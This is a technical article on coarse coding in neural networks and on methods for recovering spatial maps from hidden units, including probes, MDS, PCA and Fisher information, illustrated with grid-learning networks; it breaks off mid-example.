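# Coarse coding and the recovery of spatial layouts from the hidden units of neural networks

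## Hidden units, distributed codes and ways to recover a map

Coarse coding represents a quantity, such as a position on a map, with many broadly tuned units whose ranges overlap, rather than with a separate unit for each value. Knowing that one unit is active only places the position somewhere in a large area, but knowing which of fifty such units are active and which are inactive can narrow it down to a small one. Neural network researchers developed the idea in the 1980s, partly as a theory of how brains might represent things.

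A trained network can hold an accurate layout of a space (the arrangement of all positions relative to one another) even when no single unit marks a place. Someone who inspects the units one at a time to find out what the network has learned may therefore see no map, or may see a crude one and mistake it for the layout the network actually holds. Other methods recover the layout from many units together, but they can also mislead.

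### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each unit outputs a number, its activation, and each connection has a learned strength, its weight. A unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and turns the sum into its own activation. The units between the input and the output are hidden units, usually called neurons in the feed-forward layers of a language model.

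The classic small example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams solve it with one hidden unit in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. Both inputs feed the hidden unit and the output unit with weights of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, and the hidden unit feeds it with a weight of −2. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and comes on. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

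So the hidden unit is a "both" unit, and that label is exactly right. But Rumelhart and colleagues also let networks learn the task from examples, by a procedure that repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error at the output. One run ended, after 558 passes through the four input patterns, with a hidden unit that came on when *neither* input was on. The network solved the same task with a different hidden unit. In other words, the task alone doesn't settle what a hidden unit responds to, and someone has to look. (Units in trained networks also tend to be graded. The ones in this experiment could take any activation between 0 and 1.)

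### Local, distributed and coarse codes

With one hidden unit, looking is easy. With several, it depends on how the network divides the work among them.

In a local code, each unit stands for one item, so eight items need eight units. Rumelhart and colleagues gave a network only three hidden units and trained it to reproduce, at its output, whichever one of eight input units was on. Three on/off units have 2³ = 8 combinations, just enough for each item to have its own. If the network uses all eight, each hidden unit is on for four items and off for the other four, so being off is as informative as being on. The trained network also used some half-on activations, though it didn't need them. In a distributed code like this one, many units represent each item, and each unit helps to represent many items.

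Hinton points out in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that every unit must represent something, if only the set of inputs that turn it on, and that the code is local relative to that something. "Distributed" describes how units relate to some other list of items, much as "moving" describes an object relative to some frame of reference. We therefore can't say whether a unit belongs to a distributed code until we specify the items.

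A coarse code is a distributed code whose units have large, overlapping receptive fields. A unit's receptive field is the set of inputs, usually positions here, to which it responds. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart illustrate the idea in *Distributed Representations* with a single dot on a plane. A local code divides the plane into small, separate zones with one unit each. A coarse code covers it with larger, overlapping circles, so the dot activates several units at once and lies where their circles intersect. Although each unit locates the dot less precisely than a unit in the local code, the active units together locate it much more precisely. Within limits, larger circles give more precise positions for the same number of units. The principle also applies to sets of discrete items. Each unit can respond to a set of cities, for instance, and the active units together identify the one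 city that belongs to all of their sets.

The overlap also means that what the network learns about one item affects its predictions about similar items. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions changes the weights leading out of the units active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so its predictions about gorillas change too. In a local code, the weights from the gorilla unit would stay the same. Generalizing to similar items usually helps in spatial tasks, because what is true of one position is often roughly true of the position next to it.

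### Van Gelder's three senses of "distributed"

The philosopher Tim van Gelder noticed that researchers were using the word "distributed" for different properties. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes his 1991 analysis, which separates three of these properties.

A representation can be *extended*, with many units representing each item. This protects a network against damage, since losing one unit out of many does little harm. It can be *coarse*, with broad and overlapping receptive fields. Or it can be *superposed*, with the same units or weights representing several different things. Van Gelder thought superposition was central to distribution. His doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), already defines distribution as "multiple contents represented over the same space".

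A code can have one of these properties without another. If a network has ten identical units for Edmonton and ten others for Calgary, its code is extended, but the two cities share no units and each unit has a clear label. The three-unit code for eight items is superposed, but it needn't be spatially coarse, because the four items that share a unit may have nothing in common. A coarse code of positions is extended and superposed, and the positions that share a unit are also close together. This makes the layout recoverable, because two positions that activate mostly the same units are probably neighbours.

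Superposition also varies in degree, and it limits how much a network can store. LibreTexts gives the example of the Hopfield network, which stores whole patterns of activity in its weights. With N units, it can hold only about 0.18N distinct patterns.

Researchers who study language models now also use "superposition" in a narrower sense. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) contrasts it with composition. For example, a network might represent coloured shapes with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so that a red circle activates "red" and "circle". By van Gelder's standard this code is superposed, because the "red" neuron helps represent red circles, red squares and other red shapes. Olah would call it composition, because each *feature* still has its own neuron, and he reserves "superposition" for features that have to share neurons. The disagreement is mostly about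 which items to count, which is Hinton's point again. Van Gelder's broader sense is more useful for maps, because a unit with a wide receptive field already helps represent many places.

### The trouble with a "north unit"

Suppose a network has learned where some cities are. A researcher ranks the cities by how strongly one hidden unit responds to them and finds that the top five are all in the north. The researcher would naturally label it a "north unit".

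That label may be accurate, or it may miss most of what the unit does. The unit might respond to everything in the northern two thirds of the region, with the top five cities only slightly ahead of the rest. The label would then describe the part of the receptive field where the unit's activation gives the least information about exact position. The activation of an on/off unit with a circular receptive field stays the same as a dot moves around inside the circle. It changes only when the dot crosses the edge, so the unit helps to locate the dot there. The cities that produce the strongest responses are typically far from the edge.

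A hidden unit may also depend on a variable that the researcher didn't vary. *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) describes a network trained to track which way a simulated animal is facing. Some of its hidden units depended on direction and hardly at all on turning speed. Others depended on both, with one group most active during clockwise turns and another during anticlockwise turns. A researcher who plotted activation against direction alone could call a unit from either of these groups a "north unit" and miss its dependence on turning. The label would be much more accurate for the units that depended little on speed.

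A network can also represent north perfectly without any single unit deserving the label "north". For example, one unit might output north + east and another north − east, where "north" and "east" are the two coordinates of a place. The first unit responds most strongly to places in the northeast and the second to places in the northwest. Adding the two activations cancels the east terms and leaves twice the north coordinate. Olah mentions this kind of code, in which the features are rotated relative to the units, as a trivial sense of "distributed". A search for single units that represent north would fail on such a code, even though the rotation is geometrically simple.

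In the navigation networks of *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016), a few hidden units were highly selective for place, but many had low selectivity. Some of the less selective units responded to which environment the simulated animal was in, while the role of the others remained unclear. A figure showing only the clearest units would therefore be a poor guide to the network as a whole.

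### Tools for reading one unit or many

Researchers can identify a unit such as the "north unit" with a **response map**. They present every position to the network and colour a map by the activation of one hidden unit. *Time Makes Space* (2024) shows the maps of 40 units from a network that moves through simulated rooms, selected at random to avoid favouring the clearest examples. Each map has a score for how much the unit's activity reveals about location. With typical settings, about 80% of the active units scored above 5, compared with 0.29 for the network's inputs. Only about 10% of the hidden units counted as active, so the strongly spatial ones made up about 8% of the whole layer.

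A **comparison of distances** uses all the units at once. For each pair of places, the researcher computes the distance between their activation patterns (the square root of the summed squared differences across units) and the distance between the places in the world, then measures how well the two sets of distances correlate. The result is a correlation, not a map, and it can understate how well a coarse code represents the layout. The activation patterns of two places that share no receptive field differ by about the same amount whether the places are 500 or 1,000 kilometres apart, so the activation distances level off. The overall correlation can therefore be modest even when the code orders near neighbours well.

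**Multidimensional scaling (MDS)** turns a table of distances into a map by placing points so that the distances between them match the table as well as possible. It doesn't use the true coordinates. Rotating or flipping a map leaves every distance unchanged, so the researcher has to rotate or flip the result into position afterwards. MDS produces a map for any table, even when the match is poor, so researchers need to report the fit along with the map.

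**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Each direction corresponds to a weighted sum of the units. The first component has the largest variance, and each later one has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Plotting the first two components gives a flat picture of a space that may have hundreds of dimensions. If position is the main thing that varies, the picture may look like a map.

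Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* shows that low-dimensional pictures of hidden units can misrepresent what a network does. His network, with 300 hidden units, learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable English words, including exceptions. The first two principal components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but they put exceptions such as "give" in the wrong cluster, although the network pronounced "give" correctly. These components accounted for only about 17% of the variance. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) did better on a table of 65 averaged letter-to-sound patterns. Its two-dimensional distances had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the original distances, against 0.56 for the first two principal components. It still worked poorly on larger sets of words. Bullinaria traces part of the problem to the output weights, which both methods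 ignore, so they can emphasize high-variance directions that barely affect the output and miss low-variance directions that determine it.

The **linear probe** asks a more direct question: can a weighted sum of the activations predict position? Take n places with known coordinates and record d hidden units for each. Put the activations in a matrix H with n rows and d columns, and the coordinates in a matrix P with n rows and two columns, after subtracting the average of each column. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit the probe, chooses the weights W that minimise

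‖P − HW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution is

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀP

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, a probe with more units than places can usually fit any coordinates at all, including nonsense.

Even with the penalty, the fit proves little until the probe meets places it has not seen. The usual score is R², computed on places left out of the fit:

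R² = 1 − Σ‖pᵢ − p̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖pᵢ − p̄‖²

Here pᵢ is the true position of a held-out place, p̂ᵢ is the probe's prediction, and p̄ is the average position of the held-out places. A perfect probe scores 1. One that does only as well as always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Even at R² = 0.9, the typical error is √0.1, or about a third, of the spread of the places. If the places typically lie 300 kilometres from their average, that is an error of roughly 95 kilometres.

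Bullinaria's results show why held-out tests are needed. He used a close relative of the probe that finds the direction that best separates two groups. With 160 words, it perfectly separated long from short "i" sounds, but it also perfectly separated two groups he had assigned at random. With all 511 relevant training words, the true groups separated far better than random ones (0.98 against 0.61, where 1 is perfect), but the direction still failed on new words that the network got right. For maps, the choice of what to hold out also matters, because a single city between two fitted cities is an easier test than a whole province.

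**Intervention** means changing or removing activations or weights and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In the exclusive-or network, if the hidden unit's "both" label is right, forcing the unit off should cause an error only when both inputs are on. With both inputs on, the output unit then receives 2 instead of 0 and wrongly comes on. The other three input patterns give the same output as before because the hidden unit was already off.

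### Decodable, map-like and used

The tools support different claims, and much of the argument over "maps" in neural networks comes from sliding between them.

Position is *decodable* if an outside observer can predict it from the activations, ideally for places left out of the fit. Olah gives an example of a decodable property that he would not call a feature of the code. If a local code has one neuron for every combination of shape and colour, a linear probe can predict "red" without error by adding up the neurons for red things. Similarly, if a network has one unit per city, a probe can fit every city's position perfectly by assigning each unit the coordinates of its city. But all pairs of cities are equally far apart in activation, so the code contains no layout. Testing on held-out cities reveals this, because the unit for an unseen city was never active during the fit and the probe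 can do no better than guess the average position.

The activations are *map-like* if their arrangement mirrors the arrangement of the places. A good held-out R² is evidence of this but not proof. Position might be encoded in two faint directions among 300, while most of the variation reflects, say, how the city names are spelled. A probe would find those two directions, whereas a comparison of raw distances would mostly show spelling. It seems fair to call even a faint map a map. But the probe is fitted to the true coordinates, so only its predictions for held-out places count as evidence. MDS and PCA don't use the coordinates, so a recognisable map from either is stronger evidence in that respect, even if the researcher has rotated and stretched it to match.

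A network uses a map if its outputs depend on it. Neither a probe nor a picture can establish this, because the output weights might ignore the directions in which the layout appears. The test has to be an intervention with a specific prediction. For example, shifting the activations in the direction that stands for "further east" should change the outputs to those the network would give for a place further east. A general collapse in performance is much weaker evidence, because enough damage will break any network, with or without a map. A null result from a single unit is likewise weak evidence that the network doesn't use a map. Bullinaria built his 300-unit network so that removing any one hidden unit would make very little difference, but that didn't mean the hidden units were unused.

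## Overlapping circles on a plane: how broad units give precise positions

Hinton and colleagues use a counting argument to support the counterintuitive claim that larger circles locate a dot more precisely. They give every circle the same radius and place the centres uniformly at random over the plane. Each unit switches on or off only at the edge of its circle, so the pattern of active units changes only when the dot crosses an edge.

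The edges of the circles cut the plane into small regions, and the pattern of active units is the same throughout each region. *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012) gives each region a binary codeword, with a 1 for every unit whose field contains the region and a 0 for every other unit. Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by counting the different patterns that appear as the dot moves a standard distance. This count depends on how many edges a straight line of that length crosses.

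### Counting the edges

Let r be the radius of the circles and d the number of centres per unit of area. The dot travels a distance L in a straight line. It passes through every circle whose centre lies within r of the line, on either side. Those centres lie in a strip of length L and width 2r, which has an area of 2rL and contains about 2drL of them. (This ignores the ends of the strip, which hardly matter on a long path.) The dot crosses each circle's edge once on the way in and once on the way out, so

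crossings per unit length = 2 × 2dr = 4dr.

Doubling the radius therefore doubles the accuracy, and so does doubling the number of units. Counting edge crossings slightly overstates the number of distinct patterns, because a dot that enters a circle and leaves it without crossing another edge returns to its earlier pattern. Hinton and colleagues consider this negligible as long as many circles cover each point.

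The same argument works in k dimensions, where the fields are balls and the centres of those the line crosses fill a tube around it. The tube's cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so the number of crossings is proportional to d times r^(k−1). Hinton and colleagues give the example of a short edge segment in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to specify, so doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

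On a line, k is 1 and the radius has no effect, so broad fields don't make positions more precise. Each field is an interval with two ends, however long it is, so the dot crosses 2d ends per unit length. Broad fields help on a plane because a larger circle has a longer edge, and the edges divide one position from another.

*Value Cell Encoding Strategies* (Sullins, 1985) uses square fields in a regular arrangement, which makes the saving easy to check. On a grid of 12 × 12 small cells, a local code needs 144 units. Three 4 × 4 arrays of large cells, each three small cells wide, need 48 units, plus a few for the overhang at the edges. Each array is shifted diagonally by one small cell relative to the last, so every small cell lies in a different combination of three large ones. Counting the active units that cover each small cell locates the dot, because only the correct cell has a count of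 three. With large cells D small cells wide, the saving is a factor of D^(k−1), the same power as for the circles.

### A hundred units in a ten-by-ten square

Suppose a network has 100 units to cover a square with sides of 10, so that d = 1. The table compares four ways to use them, ignoring the edges of the square. In the second way, 50 units respond to vertical stripes, which give the dot's east–west position, and 50 respond to horizontal stripes, which give its north–south position.

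| Fields of the 100 units | Edge crossings per unit length | Share of the square inside one field |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 1 × 1 squares (local code) | 1 along an axis | 1% |
| 50 vertical and 50 horizontal stripes | 5 along an axis | 2% |
| Circles of radius 0.5 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Circles of radius 2 | 8 | 12.6% |

The circles of radius 2 give the most precise code, even though each one alone locates a dot least precisely. The small circles do even worse than their figure of 2 suggests, because they leave about 45% of the square uncovered. A dot anywhere in those gaps leaves every unit off, so the code cannot distinguish positions there.

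With radius 2, an average point lies inside 12 or 13 circles. One active unit narrows the position only to its own circle, which has an area of about 12.6. A second point at a distance s from the dot has the same pattern of active and inactive units only if no circle's edge separates the two points. With 8 random crossings per unit length, the chance of that is about e^(−8s). Adding up this chance over the plane gives an expected area of 2π/8², or about 0.1. The full pattern therefore confines the dot to roughly 0.1% of the square, an area more than a hundred times smaller than a single circle. The inactive units contribute by ruling out their own circles.

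Adding units widens the gap between the codes. With 400 units, the local code improves from 1 crossing per unit length to 2, because its accuracy grows only as the square root of the number of units. The code with circles of radius 2 improves from 8 crossings per unit length to 32.

Hinton and colleagues explain the difference by how often each unit is on. An on/off unit can convey at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and it does so only if it is on half the time. A unit in the local code is on for 1% of positions and conveys about 0.08 bits. A unit with a radius of 2 conveys about 0.55. (The units' contributions overlap, so the totals aren't simply 100 times these figures.)

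The stripes use few units, but they fail when there are two dots. Two vertical and two horizontal stripes are then active, and nothing in the pattern shows which vertical stripe goes with which horizontal one. This is the *binding problem*. It also limits what a network can do with a single dot. For example, no weighted sum of the stripe units can make an output respond at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not at (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁), for the same reason that exclusive-or needs a hidden unit. Circles avoid this particular problem because each one responds to a combination of x and y.

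### What one unit would suggest

A single unit of radius 2 responds equally everywhere inside a disc that covers an eighth of the square. Someone who recorded only this unit might conclude that the network represents the dot's position imprecisely. If they tested only positions inside the disc, they might conclude that the unit's response doesn't depend on position at all.

Hinton and colleagues suspect that neuroscientists have made the second mistake. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to complex features often have fairly large receptive fields. These fields could be part of a coarse code that locates a feature precisely, but researchers often interpret them as a step towards recognizing the feature wherever it appears.

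We can't tell which reading is right from the size of the fields alone, because their arrangement matters too. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, started from a puzzle about two brain areas. Cells in both have large fields, but only one area seems to encode location. In the other, nearly all cells respond most strongly to stimuli at the centre of gaze.

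O'Reilly and colleagues simulated the difference with a 7 × 7 array of points, 24 broadly tuned units with fixed fields, and a network that learned to report the row and column of a single lit point. They varied how many of the 24 units responded most strongly away from the centre. After 300 passes through all the positions, networks with more off-centre units made smaller errors, though each further addition helped less. Off-centre units help for the same reason that scattered circles do. A hundred equal circles with the same centre have as much total edge as a hundred scattered ones, but the dot crosses all their edges at once, so the units produce only two patterns.

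### Accuracy against resolution

Coarse coding increases accuracy but reduces resolution. Hinton defines accuracy by how far a point must move before the pattern changes, and resolution by how close two points can be and still be distinguished. With circles of radius 2, a single dot typically has to move only about an eighth of a unit to change the pattern. But two dots one unit apart activate mostly the same circles, and an observer may be unable to tell them from one dot or from some other pair. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest that the diameter of the fields should roughly equal the spacing between items present at the same time. With a diameter of 4, the square can hold about half a dozen dots. A few dots could be closer together if the units counted the dots in their fields.

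Crowding can also make absent items seem present. In an example from Sullins, three points switch on every large cell that belongs to a fourth, making it impossible to tell whether the fourth point is present. He also simulated how many random points it took to reach at least a 10% chance of error, strictly counting any two points that shared a large cell as an error. On a 128 × 128 grid with large cells 11 wide, four points were enough. In eight dimensions it took about 2,000, but only eight when the cells were half as wide as the whole space.

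Even a single dot can cause interference through the weights. When it moves half a unit, about four of the circles of radius 2 change state, roughly two turning on and two off. The other ten or so active units stay on and send the same signals as before. Hinton and colleagues therefore say that coarse coding is useful only if the right response to an item is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. The scale at which a map no longer meets this condition sets an upper limit on the size of the fields. A task that needs opposite outputs for adjacent positions would have to rely on the few units that differ.

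The edges of the space also matter when the fields are large. Hinton and colleagues treat this as a minor limitation because other problems arise first, but it matters more on a small map. In the ten-by-ten square, about 64 of the 100 centres lie within 2 units of an edge, so their circles extend beyond it. A dot moving along the border has centres on only one side and crosses about 4 circle edges per unit length, half the usual number. Once the radius exceeds the square's diagonal, about 14.1, every unit is on everywhere and the code contains no information about position.

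### Adding noise

So far the units have been perfectly reliable. Real neurons aren't, and they also respond in degrees, with activity that typically falls off gradually from the centre of the field. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, analysed this case with *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely one could estimate a quantity from noisy responses. The inverse of the Fisher information is a lower limit on the average squared error of any unbiased estimate. They found that, for a given density of units, it scales with the width of the fields, σ, as

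J ∝ σ^(D−2),

where D is the number of dimensions. The rule doesn't depend on the exact shape of the fields.

*What Does a Neuron Talk About?* (Wilke and Eurich, 1999) explains the exponent by two effects. Widening the fields increases the number of units that respond to any one position, in proportion to σ^D. But it also makes each unit's response change more slowly with position, so the unit's Fisher information falls as 1/σ². Multiplying the two gives σ^(D−2).

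The edge count has no equivalent of the second effect, because a large circle's edge is as sharp as a small one's. A rough calculation connects the two results. If each field has radius r and a blurred edge of width w, the units that help to locate the dot are mainly those whose edges lie near it, and their number grows as r^(D−1) × w. Each contributes information proportional to 1/w², so the total grows as r^(D−1)/w. If the edges stay equally sharp as the fields grow, the exponent is D − 1, as in the edge count. Stretching a bell-shaped field blurs its edge in proportion to the radius, which cancels one power of r and makes the exponent D − 2.

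The table shows what happens when the width of the fields doubles. It includes the smallest possible typical error, 1/√J, because crossings per unit length are an inverse distance, while Fisher information, J, is an inverse squared distance.

| Dimensions | Edge crossings per unit length | Fisher information | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | × ½ | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
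| 3 | × 4 | × 2 | × 0.71 |
| 6 | × 32 | × 16 | × 0.25 |

In one dimension, then, broad fields don't help, and with noise they reduce precision. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* provides some evidence of this in the brain. Neurons with sharper tuning for orientation contributed more information in large groups, although sharpness hardly mattered in small ones. But Wilke and Eurich point out that narrowing has a limit, because very narrow fields leave gaps between them, as the circles of radius 0.5 did, and the formula no longer holds.

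On a flat map, which has two dimensions, field width makes no difference to the Fisher information if the space has no boundaries. Brown and Backer's *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces* finds that in a finite space, narrow fields are better in both one and two dimensions. In three or more dimensions, there is a best width, beyond which accuracy falls. Precision is therefore a much weaker argument for broad units on a flat map than the edge count alone would suggest.

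Even this depends on how the noise in different units is related. Zhang and Sejnowski allow for some correlation between neurons, but Pouget et al. (1999) argue in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* that neither narrow nor wide fields are better in general, because the answer depends on the covariance of the noise.

Fisher information also shows where in its field a graded unit is most useful. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, warn against assuming that a neuron mainly represents whatever makes it respond most. For a common type of noise, the Fisher information at a position depends on the square of the tuning curve's slope divided by its height, so it is zero at the peak, where the slope is zero. For a bell-shaped curve with no background activity, by their formula, information is greatest about 1.4 widths from the centre, where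 the response has fallen to 37% of its peak. But the peak can be the best-represented position in a small, noisy population, or when the task is to choose between widely separated alternatives.

The shapes of single fields can still be informative. Wilke and Eurich show that if fields have different widths in different directions, the typical errors in those directions are proportional to the widths. If every field on a map is twice as long from north to south as from east to west, the smallest possible error is also twice as large from north to south. This ratio holds even if the units also respond to other, unmeasured variables. An observer can't work out the absolute size of the errors from the widths alone, because it also depends on those variables and on the number of units.

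Most artificial networks have no noise of this kind after training, and the same input always gives the same activations. In principle, three graded units could then locate a dot exactly, because each activation would give the dot's distance from one centre, and three distances fix a point on a plane as long as the centres aren't in a line. Hinton and colleagues deliberately exclude this possibility by limiting the precision of activations, since an arbitrarily precise activation could hold an unlimited amount of information. A trained network probably falls between these two cases, because its activations are precise, but later layers have to use them through a limited set of weights, and the same units may also respond to things other than position. If its units have broad fields, this may have less to do with precision than with how overlapping fields help the network respond similarly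 to neighbouring positions.

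## A network that learns only which grid points are neighbours

Hinton and colleagues chose where to put their circles, but a trained network has to learn its own arrangement from its task, which may provide little information. Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro (1993), in *Emergence of Global Structure from Local Associations*, gave networks only the identity of each point on a grid and a list of its neighbours, then looked for the grid's layout in the hidden units.

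### Labels in, neighbours out

Each grid point, or node, has one input unit and one output unit. When a node is presented, only its input unit is on, and the network has to turn on the output units for that node and all its neighbours. In a 3 × 3 grid numbered from 0 to 8, row by row, node 3 is at the left end of the middle row, so input 3 should turn on outputs 0, 3, 4 and 6. Training presents the nodes in random order, so the order gives no clue to the layout.

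The inputs carry no spatial information. Any two input patterns differ in exactly two units, so they are √2 apart whether the nodes are adjacent or at opposite corners. The target outputs carry only short-range spatial information. Two nodes share two active output units if they are adjacent or diagonal, one if they are two steps apart in a straight line, and none if they are three or more steps apart. The training data therefore doesn't directly mark opposite corners as farther apart than nodes three steps apart. If the hidden units reflect that difference, it has to come from fitting many short-range relations together.

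The first architecture, N-H-N, has N inputs, one layer of H hidden units and N outputs. It receives no distances during training. For a 5 × 5 grid and four hidden units, Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro compared the distance between each pair of nodes on the grid with the distance between their hidden activation patterns, and found R² = 0.499. This R² is the squared correlation between the two lists of distances, unlike the held-out score of a linear probe. The correlation is about 0.71, so grid distance accounts for about half the variation in hidden distance.

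A later experiment suggests one reason the figure was only half. In *Effects of Spatial and Temporal Contiguity on the Acquisition of Spatial Information*, Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro used a layout of 28 nodes and 20 hidden units. Only 66 of the 378 possible pairs were neighbours. Networks trained on labels alone gave these pairs short hidden distances and gave the other pairs longer distances that fell within a narrow range. The task requires a network to distinguish neighbours from non-neighbours, which it can do without representing the distances between non-neighbours very accurately.

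### Two units and an extra layer

Four activations are hard to plot. The second architecture, N-2-H-N, passes its input through a layer of two hidden units, so each node can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each input unit has its own two weights into this layer, so the same map could also be recovered from the weights.

The output units can't decode such a map directly. With only two inputs, an output unit's weighted sum is above its threshold on just one side of a straight line. Output 4, for the centre of the 3 × 3 grid, has to be on for the centre and off for all four corners. If the two-unit layer represents the grid without distortion, the centre lies midway between corners 0 and 8, so output 4's weighted sum for the centre is the average of its sums for those two corners. When both corner sums are below the threshold, the sum for the centre must be below it too.

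(A ring of nodes doesn't have this problem, because a straight line can cut any arc off a circle. Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro mention an earlier network by Janet Wiles that learned a ring-like task with two hidden units and no extra layer.)

They therefore added a second hidden layer of H units. Each unit divides the map along a line, with positive activations on one side and negative on the other. An output unit can combine several of these lines to isolate a small region. This is coarse coding again, but with regions bounded by straight lines instead of circles. The network for the 5 × 5 grid had 20 units in this layer.

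After training, the researchers plotted the nodes by their two activations and drew lines between neighbours. The plot often showed the grid, but in some cases the lines crossed, as if the map had been folded, even though training had converged. The network can still give the right answers with a folded map, because its second hidden layer can separate distant parts of the grid that end up side by side.

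Two changes to training helped to produce maps with the right overall structure:

- **Noise.** During training, each unit in the second hidden layer had a small chance of having its sign reversed. If only one unit's line separates two nodes, a reversal can confuse them, so the network does better to spread the nodes out and put several lines between them. From the same initial weights, a 5 × 5 network trained with noise produced a more spread-out map that matched the grid. Training took longer, and noise throughout training could prevent convergence, so the researchers suggest reducing it gradually.
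- **Landmarks.** The network first learned nine of the 25 nodes, including the corners. The researchers then froze the weights that fixed those nodes' positions on the map and trained the network on all 25. The nine landmarks gave the remaining nodes a stable frame to fit into.

The paper does not report how many maps folded, and it illustrates each remedy with only one or two networks. It shows that folding can happen and that the remedies can help, but not how often either occurs.

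### The same map, turned by 45 degrees

In one network trained on the 3 × 3 grid, the first unit in the two-unit layer followed a node's vertical position and the second its horizontal position. Another network trained on the same grid learned the same map rotated by about 45 degrees, so each unit followed a node's position along a diagonal.

Some made-up activations show what this does to the units. Suppose that in one network, unit 1 gives a node's east coordinate and unit 2 its north coordinate, with neighbours 0.5 apart. To turn this map anticlockwise by 45 degrees, replace the activations (a₁, a₂) with

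((a₁ − a₂)/√2, (a₁ + a₂)/√2).

| Node | Upright map: units 1 and 2 | Turned map: units 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0 |
| North | 0, 0.5 | −0.35, 0.35 |
| Northeast | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.71 |
| East | 0.5, 0 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Southeast | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.71, 0 |
| Centre | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the upright map, unit 1 is equally active for the three eastern nodes and less active for the rest, so a researcher would call it an "east unit". In the turned map, it is most active for the southeast corner and has an activation of 0 for the northeast corner, so it now looks like a "southeast unit".

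But every distance is the same. The northeast and southeast corners are 1 apart in the upright map, and in the turned map they are √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1 apart. In general, if two nodes differ by Δ₁ on unit 1 and Δ₂ on unit 2, the squared distance after the turn is

(Δ₁ − Δ₂)²/2 + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)²/2 = Δ₁² + Δ₂²,

which was the squared distance before it.

The network's outputs needn't change either. Each unit in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. Turning the weights (w₁, w₂) through the same angle leaves that sum unchanged for every node. The two networks give identical answers, so they have the same training error.

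This is the "north + east" code from the earlier invented example, but here ordinary training produced it. The layout is the same in both networks, and the label "east unit" only describes how the map happens to be oriented relative to the units. If the map were turned by 20 degrees, neither unit would have a convenient compass name, but the map would be just as good.

Intervening on one unit does not remove the difficulty either. Holding unit 1 at 0 in the upright map collapses the nine nodes onto three points, one for each row. In the turned map, it collapses them onto five points along a diagonal. Each intervention does real damage and supports the label for the unit in that network. But the two networks have the same map in different orientations, so it would be wrong to conclude that one organises space by rows and columns and the other by diagonals.

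### When some axes are better than others

The argument assumes that the layer has room for the map at every angle. The two units' activations lie between −1 and 1, so the map has to fit inside a square. If each activation can reach 0.95, neighbours in an upright 3 × 3 grid can be up to 0.95 apart. If the grid is turned 45 degrees, its corners point towards the sides of the square, and neighbours can be at most 0.67 apart.

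Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro trained a 5 × 5 network with noise during the landmark stage and found that the four corner landmarks moved towards the corners of the activation square, more so with more noise. They explain this spread as protection against noise. The spread also favours an upright map, because a square grid can fill the activation square only in that orientation.

The limits on activation make some directions better than others, so a unit's label may reflect more than chance. But the limits don't force the map upright, as the 45-degree solution shows. The weight a label deserves depends on whether anything in the network or its training distinguishes the units' own axes from other directions.

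### From a table of distances to a map

With two hidden units, the researcher can plot the activations directly. With four or twenty, one option is to apply MDS to the distances between activation patterns. Classical MDS, the simplest version, works in four steps, which Wickelmaier (2003), in *An Introduction to MDS*, sets out as follows:

1. Square every distance in the table. Call the result D².
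2. "Double-centre" the squared distances: subtract the average of each row and the average of each column, add back the average of the whole table, and multiply by −½.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, B, that have the largest positive eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a column of numbers that B only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which B does so.
4. Scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first gives every point's first coordinate, and the second gives its second coordinate.

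In matrix notation, step 2 is

B = −½ J D² J, with J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ,

where n is the number of points, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

The second step works because of how squared distances depend on positions. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the positions of two points, measured from the centre of all the points, then

dᵢⱼ² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ.

Double-centring cancels the first two terms, which each depend on only one point, and leaves xᵢ·xⱼ, the inner product of the two positions. The matrix B therefore equals XXᵀ, where X is the matrix of coordinates, and an X that satisfies this equation can be computed from the eigenvectors of B.

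Suppose four towns, called West, North, East and South, produce activation patterns with these distances:

| | West | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0 | 4 | √20 | 2 |
| North | 4 | 0 | 2 | √20 |
| East | √20 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| South | 2 | √20 | 4 | 0 |

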